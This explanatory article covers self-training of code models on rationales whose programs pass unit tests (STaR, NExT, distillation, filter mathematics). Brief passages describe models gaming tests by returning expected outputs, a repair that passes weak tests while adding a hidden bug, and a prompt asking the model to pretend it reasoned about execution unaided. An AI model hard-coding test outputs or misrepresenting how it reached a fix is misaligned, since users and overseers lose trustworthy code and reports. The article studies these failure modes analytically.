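# Training language models on reasoning that led to code passing its unit tests

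## Rationales, unit tests and the self-training loop

A language model can produce its own training data for programming. Given a problem, the model writes out its reasoning in plain language, then a program, and a computer runs the program on a set of tests. If the program passes every test, the reasoning and the program go into a dataset for further training. Otherwise, both are discarded. The reasoning is called a rationale, a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. The procedure descends from the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in *STaR* (2022) for questions with a single right answer. Developers still use versions of it to train models to write code.

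### One problem, four attempts

For example, a model might be asked to write a Python function `second_largest(nums)` that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. A unit test is a small automatic check that a program gives the expected output for a given input. This problem has three unit tests, and the expected outputs are 2 for `[1, 2, 3]`, 4 for `[5, 5, 4]` and -7 for `[-1, -7]`. In this example, the model makes four attempts.

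| Attempt | Rationale | Program | Tests passed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Remove duplicates, sort, and take the second value from the end. | `return sorted(set(nums))[-2]` | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| B | Sort the list and take the second value from the end. | `return sorted(nums)[-2]` | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| C | Remove duplicates, sort, and take the second value from the top. | `return sorted(set(nums))[1]` | 1 of 3 | 0 |
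| D | The largest number comes first in the list. Ignore every copy of it and take the largest of the rest. | `return max(n for n in nums if n != max(nums))` | 3 of 3 | 1 |

The last column gives the binary reward, which is 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, so attempt B gets 0 despite passing two tests. The test filter keeps only the pairs with a reward of 1, so A and D become training data. Discarding C is somewhat wasteful, since its rationale is sound and the only mistake is an index that counts from the wrong end. D is kept even though its first sentence is false (in `[1, 2, 3]` the largest number comes last), because the filter checks only the program's outputs and the program didn't rely on that sentence.

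Fine-tuning then continues the model's training on the remaining pairs. For attempt A, the input is the problem and the target is the rationale followed by the program. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each token (a word or part of one) in the target more probable given the problem and the target tokens before it. It does this by minimizing $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the problem and $y$ the target.

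The four attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. At every step it gives each token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, write this as

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\gamma)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\gamma)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the temperature. If only two tokens are in the running, with scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the first about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 it always takes the top-scoring token. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives the usual name for this, greedy decoding, and under it all four attempts would have come out the same.

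The usual measure of success over repeated attempts is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, estimate it by drawing $n$ samples per problem, counting the $c$ that pass, and averaging over problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

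The ratio is the chance that k programs picked from the n are all failures. With two passes in four, pass@1 is 1/2 and pass@2 is 5/6. The shortcut $1-(1-\hat{p})^k$, where $\hat{p}$ is the measured pass@1, would give 3/4 for pass@2, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. On their 164 hand-written problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The test filter is useful largely because a model can fail a problem on most tries and still produce a passing program within a hundred, and one passing program is enough for a training example. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best sampling temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, where more varied samples help.

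### Why the model writes its own rationales

Programmers publish a lot of code but little of the reasoning behind it. Paying people to write rationales is expensive, and Zelikman and colleagues considered it infeasible to do so for every interesting kind of problem. Hand-made templates can produce rationales automatically, but mostly for problems with a known general solution.

Problems that come with unit tests are far easier to find, because teachers, contest organizers and programmers write tests for their own purposes. The Mostly Basic Programming Problems dataset (MBPP) has 974 tasks, which *Dr. Boot* (2025) describes as typically a sentence long, with the tests in the prompt. APPS, a harder collection, has 10,000 problems. *rStar-Coder* (2025) gathered 37,754 expert-written competition problems from public sources and used them as seeds for synthetic ones. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with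 Large Language Models* (2025) puts the finished dataset at 418,000 problems.

Some evidence also suggests that a model learns better from its own solutions than from human ones. Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 questions from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-L on one solution per question, using human solutions in one run and the model's own in the other. The model's own solutions gave the better result. They suspect that these solutions are closer to what the model would write anyway. The experiment was on mathematics, so it is at most suggestive for code.

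### The STaR loop

STaR's loop starts with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known final answers but no rationales, and a few worked examples (say, ten) with rationales.

1. Put the worked examples in front of each question. The model continues the pattern and writes a rationale before its answer. This is few-shot prompting, and it changes none of the model's weights.
2. Take one rationale and one answer per question, by greedy decoding.
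3. Keep the rationale if the answer matches the known one, and discard it otherwise.
4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on what remains.
5. Go back to the questions with the fine-tuned model, and repeat until accuracy levels off.

One pass through these steps is a round, and repeated rounds form a self-training loop. In step 4, the newest model supplies the data, but training always restarts from the original model. Zelikman and colleagues chose this approach to avoid overfitting. It also means that weak rationales from the first round do not stay in the weights through every later round.

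Nobody reads the rationales. The loop relies on the assumption, stated by Zelikman and colleagues, that rationales leading to right answers are better than those leading to wrong ones. This is plausible as a claim about averages, which allows for exceptions like attempt D above. The full method also includes rationalization, in which the model sees the right answer and writes a rationale that reaches it. The paper derives the filter as an approximation to a reinforcement-learning objective.

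Zelikman and colleagues tested the loop on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They mainly compared it with direct fine-tuning, which trains the model to output the answer with no rationale. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, direct fine-tuning reached 60.0%. STaR without rationalization reached 68.8%, though its filter left it with only 69.7% of the training questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, direct fine-tuning reached 5.8% and STaR without rationalization reached 10.1% after training on a quarter of the problems. Few-shot prompting with rationales and no fine-tuning reached 36.6% on CommonsenseQA and 3.1% on GSM8K.

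These results come from a small model in 2022, and the 10.1% on GSM8K is now only of historical interest. The comparison with direct fine-tuning is still relevant, but most of the gain depended on keeping the worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning. The run that did this reached 68.8%, while the same loop without the examples reached 60.9%, barely ahead of direct fine-tuning. The loop also needs a model that already gets some questions right for the right reasons. It could not get started with GPT-2, a smaller and older model, even on arithmetic.

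STaR was inspired by expert iteration, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced with experiments on the board game Hex. In expert iteration, a slow tree search finds good moves, a fast neural network learns to imitate them, and the improved network guides the next search. STaR has become a standard comparison, and *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses it as the main iterative baseline.

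### From matching answers to running tests

For code, step 3 has to change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the code version of STaR as the same method, except that it runs tests instead of checking answers and counts a solution as correct when all tests pass. This changes both what gets into the dataset and how often something gets in by accident.

Unlike a multiple-choice question, a programming problem has an unlimited number of right answers, so comparing a sample with a reference solution is a poor way to judge whether it is correct. If attempt A were the reference, attempt C would match it almost character for character despite being wrong, while attempt D would look nothing like it despite being right. Chen and colleagues found at scale that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a text-overlap score from machine translation. Running the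 tests avoids this difficulty and allows several different solutions to the same problem into the training data.

Singh and colleagues used this method in 2023. They drew 64 samples for each introductory APPS problem at temperature 0.7 and kept those that passed the tests, up to ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the dataset. Their mathematics prompts contained step-by-step solutions, but their code prompts contained example programs, so they filtered programs without paying much attention to rationales. In *NExT*, Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024) sampled a rationale together with each program and kept the pairs whose programs passed the unit tests.

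Unit tests are also harder to pass by luck than multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses on a five-option question is right about 20% of the time, regardless of its rationale, and simple heuristics such as word similarity raise that to around 30%. A fair number of the rationales that STaR kept on CommonsenseQA may therefore have had little to do with the answer. A program has to produce the right output for every test input, and Chen and colleagues' problems have 7.7 tests each on average, so an arbitrary program has almost no chance of passing.

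A false pass, in which a wrong program passes by luck, is still possible when the tests cover too few cases. If the tests above had left out the list `[5, 5, 4]`, attempt B would have passed, and a wrong program and its wrong rationale would have gone into the training data. If a function answers yes or no and its three tests all expect `True`, a program that only runs `return True` would pass. The opposite error is a false fail, in which a correct program fails the tests, perhaps because they require a list in one order when the problem allows any.

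Unit tests also take more work to use than an answer key. They require running thousands of untrusted programs, some of which may delete files or never stop, so Chen and colleagues built an isolated environment (a sandbox) to run them in. The benefit is a training signal that depends on what the program does. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, concludes that self-training works where answers can be checked, such as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't.

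### Self-training and distillation

So far the model has learned from its own samples. In distillation, a second and usually stronger model (the teacher) writes the rationales and programs, and the model being trained (the student) learns from those. The same test filter applies to both methods, and the term rejection-sampling fine-tuning covers both. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) defines the term as generating several candidate solutions, filtering them with a verifiable reward and fine-tuning only on the correct ones.

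DeepSeek used both routes with its R1 model. Late in R1's reinforcement learning, its developers sampled from the model, filtered the output and fine-tuned on roughly 800,000 samples, about three quarters of them reasoning problems, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). This is close to a round of self-training. They also used distillation, fine-tuning much smaller Qwen models on about 800,000 samples curated with R1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that the Qwen models did better than small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning.

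Distillation is now the more common route among open models. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) describes synthetic data from strong teachers as the basis of recent open reasoning models. For example, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected about 165,000 coding problems for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* and had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B write the solutions. When a problem had usable tests, they kept only the rationales that led to correct code. For the other problems, they generally kept the longer rationales, assuming that length reflects more thorough analysis. The resulting dataset mixes tested and untested material, with 1.9 million Python rationales, 1.0 million in C++ and 1.3 million that involve tool calls. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), another project with NVIDIA's Nemotron models, used 1.2 million rationales from DeepSeek-V4-Flash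 to fine-tune a student, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise.

A self-training loop can only collect solutions to problems the model already solves some of the time, while a teacher can supply solutions to problems the student never solves. On MATH, Singh and colleagues found that the small PaLM 2-S learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from its own, which they think is probably because the larger model had solved more of the questions. So when distillation on a strong teacher's passing programs improves a student, the cause could be the teacher, the filter or both, and separating them takes a second run with the same teacher and no filter. Self-training rules out an outside teacher as the cause, but it also needs a run without the filter, since a model may gain from extra practice at the task's format.

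## A complete example: teaching a model to repair programs

NExT, short for Naturalized Execution Tuning, is a self-training loop for program repair. The model receives a program with a bug, writes a rationale explaining what is wrong, and then writes a corrected program. Ni and colleagues developed the method at Google DeepMind using PaLM 2-L and published it in 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced PaLM 2, so the scores below don't show what models can repair today. The comparisons between training runs are still informative because Ni and colleagues ran the same loop with and without rationales, and with and without execution traces. An execution trace is the interpreter's record of variable values as a program runs.

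### The input and its execution trace

A repair task has four parts: an instruction, a buggy program, the unit tests, and a trace of the buggy program on each test. Take the function `second_largest` again. Suppose someone tries to write it by collecting every number smaller than the largest and returning the maximum of those, but types `<=` instead of `<`. In NExT's format, the trace for the test `[1, 2, 3]` looks like this:

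```python
def second_largest(nums):      # (0) nums=[1, 2, 3];
    top = max(nums)            # (1) top=3;
    rest = []                  # (2) rest=[];
    for n in nums:             # (3) n=1; (5) n=2; (7) n=3; (9) NO_CHANGE;
        if n <= top:
            rest.append(n)     # (4) rest=[1]; (6) rest=[1, 2]; (8) rest=[1, 2, 3];
    return max(rest)           # (10) __return__=3;

assert second_largest([1, 2, 3]) == 2   # (11) __exception__ = AssertionError()
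```

The trace is written in comments, so the program stays intact. The numbers in brackets give the order of execution, and each entry lists only the variables that changed at that step. `NO_CHANGE` marks a step that ran without changing anything, such as step 9, where the loop runs out of numbers. Lines that never ran get no comment. The `if` line has none either, because the tracing tool doesn't record whether a condition held, but that is easy to infer because the next line ran. For long loops, the format keeps only the first few entries and the last one.

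The bug is easy to find in this trace. The list `rest` should leave out the largest number, but at step 8 it contains 3. Without the trace, the model would have to work out these values itself, and small errors add up. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) gives the example of a model that simulates each step correctly 98% of the time, and so gets through 50 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

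Traces can be very long, so the compact format matters. With traces for all three tests included, 95% of Ni and colleagues' repair tasks fit into 2,048 tokens, compared with only 60% in Scratchpad, an older format that writes out the variables for every executed line. NExT's format covers only Python code, so it can't follow a call into the C code of a library such as numpy. It also prints every list in full, and it suits short functions better than large programs.

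In the first round, the prompt also contains three worked examples with rationales that Ni and colleagues wrote by hand. The prompt presents the traces as a "cheatsheet" and includes the instruction to "pretend you did all the reasoning about execution yourself". The resulting rationales read as if the model had traced the program unaided. This may partly explain why the trained model can still repair many programs when the trace is missing.

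### The repair tasks

MBPP supplies problems, tests and correct solutions, but Ni and colleagues also needed thousands of incorrect programs. They moved half of MBPP's 500 test problems into the training set, which gave them 624 problems for training and 90 for development. For each problem, they took 100 programs that language models had written for an earlier project and kept at most 20 that failed the tests. The resulting dataset, MBPP-R, has 10,047 repair tasks for training and 1,468 for development, and the two sets share no problems.

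The development set's 1,468 tasks come from 90 problems, or about 16 buggy programs per problem, so it is less varied than its size suggests. It also leans toward hard problems, because the models often produced fewer than 20 failures on easy ones.

Ni and colleagues used a second benchmark, HumanEvalFix-Plus, only for testing. It has more rigorous tests and 164 buggy programs based on the problems that Chen and colleagues wrote to test Codex. The functions are about as short as those in MBPP, but the topics and algorithms may differ, so the benchmark gives some indication whether the training carries over to new material.

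### The training loop

For an instruction $x$, a buggy program $\tilde{y}$, tests $T$ and traces $\epsilon$, the model with weights $\theta$ samples a rationale $\hat{r}$ and a fix $\hat{y}$ together:

$$(\hat{r}, \hat{y}) \sim P_\theta(r, y \mid x, \tilde{y}, T, \epsilon)$$

The rationale comes first, so every token of the fix can depend on it. The full procedure is as follows.

1. Select the training tasks that the original model rarely solves.
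2. Sample several dozen rationale-and-fix pairs for each selected task at temperature 0.8. The first round uses the original model with the three worked examples in the prompt. Later rounds use the newest model and leave the examples out.
3. Extract the fixed program from each reply, run it and apply the test filter.
4. Fine-tune the original PaLM 2-L on the remaining pairs, with the instruction, buggy program, tests and traces as the input.
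5. Return to step 2 with the fine-tuned model. After ten rounds, take the model with the highest pass@1 on the development set.

Like STaR, NExT starts each round of fine-tuning from the original weights. STaR takes one greedy answer per task, but NExT draws many random samples, so a task contributes training data if any sample passes. NExT also has no rationalization step. The model never sees a correct program for the task it is working on, although the prompt includes the tests.

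Ni and colleagues report their MBPP-R results on the same development set they used in step 5 to pick the best of ten models, which overstates the chosen model's score a little. This is very unlikely to matter for a gain of 26 points, but it is a reason not to read much into gaps of one or two points between training runs.

### A repair that passes its tests

One of Ni and colleagues' published examples shows how the trained model uses a trace. The task is to remove leading zeros from an IP address, so that `216.08.094.196` becomes `216.8.94.196`. The buggy program splits the address at the dots and always loops over four parts. One test contains an address with only three parts, and its trace ends in an `IndexError` at `i=3`. The model correctly writes in its rationale that the list has length 3, so the fourth pass through the loop fails. The fix loops over however many parts there are.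 It passes all three tests, and the paper labels it correct.

However, the model made a second change. The original program removed leading zeros by converting each part to an integer and back. The repaired program does the same, then strips any remaining zeros from the left. This turns a part that is just `0` into an empty string, so `10.0.0.1`, which the original program handled correctly, becomes `10...1`. None of the three tests has a part equal to zero. Filtering with these tests would add this false pass to the training data, along with a rationale that omits the new bug. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that fixes can overfit to the tests, and found such a case when reading samples by hand.

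Traces have a similar limitation, since they record only what happened when the program ran. In another example, a function that should return the start and end positions of a word crashes because it calls Python's `tuple` with two arguments. The same line also calculates an end position that is off by one character. The trace shows the crash but no positions, and the trained model addresses only the crash. Ni and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on traces makes a model rely on them more, and so more likely to miss bugs that the trace doesn't show.

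### Fix rates with and without rationales and traces

On MBPP-R, training raised pass@1 from 23.2% to 49.3% and pass@25 from 65.0% to 79.4%. With the same kind of prompt and no training, GPT-3.5 reached 42.9% pass@1 and GPT-4 reached 63.2%.

The gain shrinks as the number of samples grows, from 26.1 points at pass@1 to 14.4 points at pass@25. The model partly learned to produce on the first try fixes that it could already find within 25 tries. But pass@25 rose as well, so the trained model also repaired programs that the original model usually failed to repair in 25 tries.

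To find out where the gain came from, Ni and colleagues repeated the training without rationales, without traces, and without either. The table shows percentage scores for the four trained versions and for the untrained model under the same four conditions. HE+ stands for HumanEvalFix-Plus.

| PaLM 2-L | Rationales | Traces | MBPP-R pass@1 | MBPP-R pass@25 | HE+ pass@1 | HE+ pass@25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
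| Untrained | Yes | Yes | 23.2 | 65.0 | 32.2 | 81.5 |
| Untrained | No | Yes | 25.7 | 60.0 | 45.3 | 85.4 |
| Untrained | Yes | No | 16.3 | 64.8 | 30.3 | 83.3 |
| Untrained | No | No | 23.1 | 64.5 | 43.2 | 87.7 |
| Trained | Yes | Yes | 49.3 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 76.5 |
| Trained | No | Yes | 51.1 | 71.8 | 44.5 | 69.4 |
| Trained | Yes | No | 44.1 | 75.0 | 38.1 | 71.5 |
| Trained | No | No | 44.9 | 67.8 | 31.4 | 54.1 |

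On MBPP-R, rationales made almost no difference to pass@1. The model trained on fixes alone scored 51.1%, and the full method, which includes rationales, scored 49.3%. The fixes-only model started from 25.7%, so it gained about as much from training as the full method did. With more samples, the full method scored higher, with 73.5% against 67.9% at pass@10 and 79.4% against 71.8% at pass@25. The pattern was the same in the runs without traces, where rationales lowered pass@1 by 0.8 points and raised pass@25 by 7.2.

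Ni and colleagues attribute this to diversity. A model that writes a rationale first can identify a different line as the bug or propose a different approach in each sample, then write code to match, while one that goes straight to the code may keep producing variants of the same fix. This mechanism seems plausible to me, but pass@25 is only indirect evidence for it. Counting distinct fixes would be a better test.

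Traces helped at every number of samples. In the runs with rationales, traces added 5.2 points at pass@1 and 4.4 at pass@25, and the gains without rationales were similar. The models with and without traces scored about the same on the training tasks, but those with traces did better on new problems, so traces seem to have helped the model learn something more general than fixes for particular programs.

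Running a program to get its trace is sometimes slow or impossible, so Ni and colleagues also tested the fully trained model with the traces removed from its input. It still reached 40.8% at pass@1, compared with 16.3% for the untrained model under the same conditions. (Their summary table lists 19.0% for the untrained model, but that figure comes from greedy decoding.) A model trained without traces from the start did somewhat better, at 44.1%. Much of what the model learned from NExT therefore doesn't depend on having a trace.

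### A weaker result on the second benchmark

The results on HumanEvalFix-Plus are less favorable. The abstract of the 2024 preprint gives a gain of 14.3 points, but the results table shows an increase from 32.2% to 42.5%, which is 10.3 points. Ni and colleagues corrected the figure in the abstract of the conference version. The model trained without rationales scored 44.5%, two points above the full method. This is best read as a tie, because two points on 164 programs is a difference of about three programs.

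The choice of baseline is a bigger problem than the error in the abstract. The 32.2% comes from asking the untrained model for a rationale and then a fix. When Ni and colleagues asked the same model for the fix alone, it scored 45.3%, higher than any trained version. PaLM 2-L therefore did worse on this benchmark when it had to write a rationale first, and ten rounds of training recovered most of that loss. On MBPP-R, the untrained model scored similarly with the two prompts (23.2% and 25.7%), so the choice of baseline doesn't explain the large gain there.

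Other models behaved similarly. Ni and colleagues gave traces to six untrained models, using greedy decoding, and compared prompts with and without a request for rationales. Rationales left the average fix rate on MBPP-R almost unchanged, at 31.3% against 30.9%, and lowered it on HumanEvalFix-Plus from 56.2% to 48.4%. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a model specialized in code, dropped from 57.3% to 30.5%. Ni and colleagues also found that some of PaLM 2-L's rationales mentioned exceptions that didn't occur in the traces. A false statement like that can lead the model to write a wrong fix it would otherwise have avoided.

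Training also made the model worse at repeated sampling on this benchmark, probably because ten rounds on MBPP-R narrowed the range of fixes it would try. Pass@25 fell from 81.5% to 76.5% for the full method, and every other version lost more. Rationales reduced the loss. Among the versions without traces, the one without rationales fell from 87.7% to 54.1%, while the one with rationales scored 71.5% after training. This 17-point gap is the largest effect of rationales in the trained models' results.

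The results give little reason to train on rationales if a system will submit a single fix, and rationales make each sample longer, so it takes more compute to generate. They help more when a system can draw many samples and use tests to pick one that passes, which is common in programming and is also how a self-training loop collects its data. Rationales also seem to help a model apply what it has learned to new problems, at least when it has no traces. They give a developer an explanation of the fix too, though the explanation can be wrong even when the fix passes its tests.

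None of these runs isolates the effect of the test filter, because every trained version used it.

### Later work on execution

Traces help with some kinds of repair more than others. Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, added traces to repair prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without training either model. They used three datasets, and only two of the six combinations of model and dataset, both with GPT-4, showed a clear improvement over prompts that simply included a failing test. On two of the datasets, GPT-4's failed repairs tended to have longer traces than its successful ones.

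Adnan and Kuhn tried inline traces much like NExT's on programs that four Qwen2.5 models had failed to repair in five attempts. They compared repair using traces with generating the same number of new programs from scratch. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, traces led to 299 repairs out of 1,014, and starting from scratch led to 227. On the competition problems of LiveCodeBench, traces led to 22 repairs out of 449 and starting from scratch led to 29, a difference that could be due to chance. Adnan and Kuhn conclude that a trace helps when the model can see the failing input and the fault is a slip in the code, such as a wrong condition. A trace is less useful when the whole algorithm is wrong, because it only records what the wrong algorithm does. NExT's gains came on MBPP-R, whose short functions and visible tests suit traces.

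NExT gives the model the trace and trains it to reason about it, while much of the work from 2025 and 2026 trains the model to predict what the interpreter would do. Meta trained its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (*CWM*, 2025) on large numbers of Python traces. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on traces rewritten as plain-language explanations, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions of a program's output. Other papers, including *ExecVerify* (2026), *StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), also reward correct predictions of variable values partway through the run, because a model can reach the right output through wrong steps.

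## What a pass/fail filter selects

STaR and NExT train a model on rationales whose answers or programs pass a check. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate the mix of rationales that remains after filtering, and from that mix tell when the filter improves the model's reasoning.

### The filtered distribution

For a problem $x$, the model writes a rationale $r$ with probability $p(r \mid x)$ and then a program. Let $s(x,r)$ be the chance that a program written after $r$ passes all the tests. Among the samples that pass, the rationale $r$ then appears with probability

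$$p(r \mid x, \text{pass}) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\, s(x,r)}{\sum_{r'} p(r' \mid x)\, s(x,r')}$$

The denominator is the model's overall pass rate on the problem. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for rationales that lead to correct answers.

The filter multiplies each rationale's original probability by its chance of leading to passing code. If the model writes two rationales equally often, and one leads to a pass three times as often as the other, that one will be three times as common in the training data. A rationale's truth matters only when it makes a pass more likely, which is why the filter kept attempt D at `second_largest` despite its false sentence. The filter also can't add rationales that the model never writes, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

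Fine-tuning moves the model toward the filtered distribution. If $q$ is the distribution of passing rationale-program pairs $z$, then training on those pairs minimizes the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, as *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_z q(z \mid x) \log \frac{q(z \mid x)}{p_\theta(z \mid x)}$$

This is zero only when the model reproduces $q$ exactly. In practice the model trains on a finite set of samples and can overfit to them.

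### Sound and flawed rationales

Suppose 40% of a model's rationales are sound and lead to a pass 90% of the time, while the other 60% are flawed and lead to a pass 20% of the time. Out of 100 samples, 36 pass with a sound rationale and 12 pass with a flawed one, so 75% of the rationales that pass are sound. If the fine-tuned model reproduces that mix, an average of 67.5 of its next 100 samples pass with a sound rationale and 5 with a flawed one, which raises the sound share of passing rationales to about 93%.

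Each round multiplies the ratio of sound to flawed rationales by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The speed of improvement therefore depends only on the ratio of the two pass rates. In the table, the pass rate of sound rationales stays at 90% while that of flawed ones varies.

| Pass rate of flawed rationales | Sound at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 75% | 93% | 98% |
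| 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| 90% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 100% | 40% | 38% | 35% | 33% |

If flawed rationales pass as often as sound ones, the filter still discards a tenth of the samples but doesn't change the proportion of rationales that are flawed. If they pass more often, the filter increases that proportion. This could happen if the prompt shows the tests and some rationales propose returning the expected outputs. Programs that do this always pass, while a sound plan sometimes fails because of a coding error.

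The calculation assumes that the model copies the filtered mix of rationales exactly and that the two pass rates stay fixed. The second assumption is harder to defend, because the model also trains on the programs and so learns to write passing code after a flawed rationale. If it reproduced the passing pairs perfectly, every new sample on those problems would pass, and the share of sound rationales would stay at 75% however many rounds followed. Fixed rates are more realistic when each round brings new problems. Weak tests narrow the gap between the two rates because they let more wrong programs through.

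Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It applies to GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question. If sound rationales lead to correct answers more often than flawed ones do, and the groups of answers are large enough, training makes sound rationales more likely. They acknowledge that the first condition can fail, and that training may then reinforce flawed reasoning.

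Their experiment on mathematics problems suggests that the improvement can also stall. They trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning and had another model judge its rationales. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. This fits the calculation above, because checking answers filters out very few responses once almost every answer is correct.

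### Rationales as latent variables

A set of programming problems with tests contains no rationales. A rationale can therefore be treated as a latent variable, a quantity that helps produce the data but doesn't appear in it. *BRiTE* (Zhong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting models with latent variables, to language models, and derives STaR and rejection-sampling fine-tuning as special cases.

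The goal is to raise the log of the pass rate, $\log \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, s(x,r)$. No computer can add up every possible rationale, so the method works with a lower bound. For any distribution $q$ over rationales,

$$\log \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, s(x,r) \;\ge\; \sum_r q(r) \log \frac{p(r \mid x)\, s(x,r)}{q(r)}$$

The two sides are equal when $q$ is the filtered distribution. The expectation step sets $q$ to that distribution, and the maximization step changes the model's weights to raise the right-hand side. If both steps are exact, the pass rate can't fall. In a self-training loop, sampling and filtering approximate the expectation step, and fine-tuning approximates the maximization step. Zhong and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds, the best round falls short of the optimum by an amount at most proportional to $1/T$. Their proof assumes that the objective is concave, so it has no separate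 local peaks. The objectives of large neural networks generally aren't concave.

Sampling approximates the expectation step poorly on hard problems because few samples pass. BRiTE instead uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write rationales that make a known correct answer likely, then fine-tunes on the results. Zhong and colleagues compared BRiTE with rejection sampling on DeepSeek Coder 6.7B. BRiTE scored higher on the 164 problems in HumanEval (81.7% against 79.3%) but slightly lower when the same problems had more tests (72.6% against 73.2%). It also scored higher on the full BigCodeBench (36.3% against 35.6%) and on its hard subset (15.5% against 11.5%), though only the difference on the hard subset is large. BRiTE may be more useful where training problems lack unit tests, because it doesn't need them.

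### The link to policy gradients

Zelikman and colleagues also connect STaR to reinforcement learning. Let $R(x,y)$ be the binary reward for program $y$. The model's expected total reward over the training problems is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(r,y) \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\left[R(x_i,y)\right]$$

Each expectation is a sum of probabilities multiplied by rewards. The rewards don't depend on the weights $\theta$, so only the probabilities have a gradient. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient of the whole expression is

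$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(r,y) \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\left[R(x_i,y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(r,y \mid x_i)\right]$$

The term $\nabla \log p_\theta(r,y \mid x_i)$ is the direction that makes a sampled rationale and program more probable. The reward multiplies this term, so a failed sample, with a reward of 0, contributes nothing, while a passing sample, with a reward of 1, contributes the same gradient as in ordinary fine-tuning. One small fine-tuning step on fresh passing samples is therefore a REINFORCE policy-gradient step.

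STaR departs from this formula in two ways. It decodes answers greedily, which makes the estimate less noisy but may bias which rationales it explores. Like NExT, it also takes many gradient steps on the same batch, although the formula requires new samples whenever the weights change.

### Why easy problems fill the dataset

If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 5%, filtering 100 samples of each leaves about 90 training examples for the first and 5 for the second. Zhou and colleagues show that rejection-sampling fine-tuning therefore weights every problem by the model's accuracy on it. They also find a bias toward easy questions in GRPO, though GRPO learns nothing from a group of samples that all pass.

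Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, measured the effect on puzzles whose answer is a single whole number, such as how many integers in a range meet several conditions. He drew 192 samples from Qwen3-4B-Base for each of 100 problems, 34 of them hard. The hard problems produced 595 of the 7,961 distinct correct samples, or 7.5%, and five problems produced none.

A cap on the number of samples per problem reduces this imbalance. Another correction is to average the gradient over each problem's passing samples, so that every solved problem counts about equally. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that this changes the goal of training. Without the averaging, training maximizes the mean pass rate, so a gain of five percentage points counts the same on any problem. With the averaging and enough samples, it approximately maximizes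 the mean logarithm of the pass rate, so going from 5% to 10% counts as much as going from 45% to 90%. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm. A model that solved every problem would be optimal under both goals.

Neither correction helps with a problem that the model never solves. Every sample for that problem has a reward of 0, so the problem contributes no gradient. More elaborate policy-gradient methods have the same limitation. Zelikman and colleagues found that STaR without rationalization eventually stops solving new training problems for this reason.

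### Compared with online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning uses the same test reward but draws new samples from the current model throughout training. GRPO typically samples a small group of programs for each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The resulting advantage is positive for programs that pass and negative for those that fail, so GRPO pushes the model away from failed attempts, while the test filter only leaves them out. In the first example above, with pass rates of 90% and 20%, sound rationales would get an average advantage of about 0.84 and flawed ones about -0.56.

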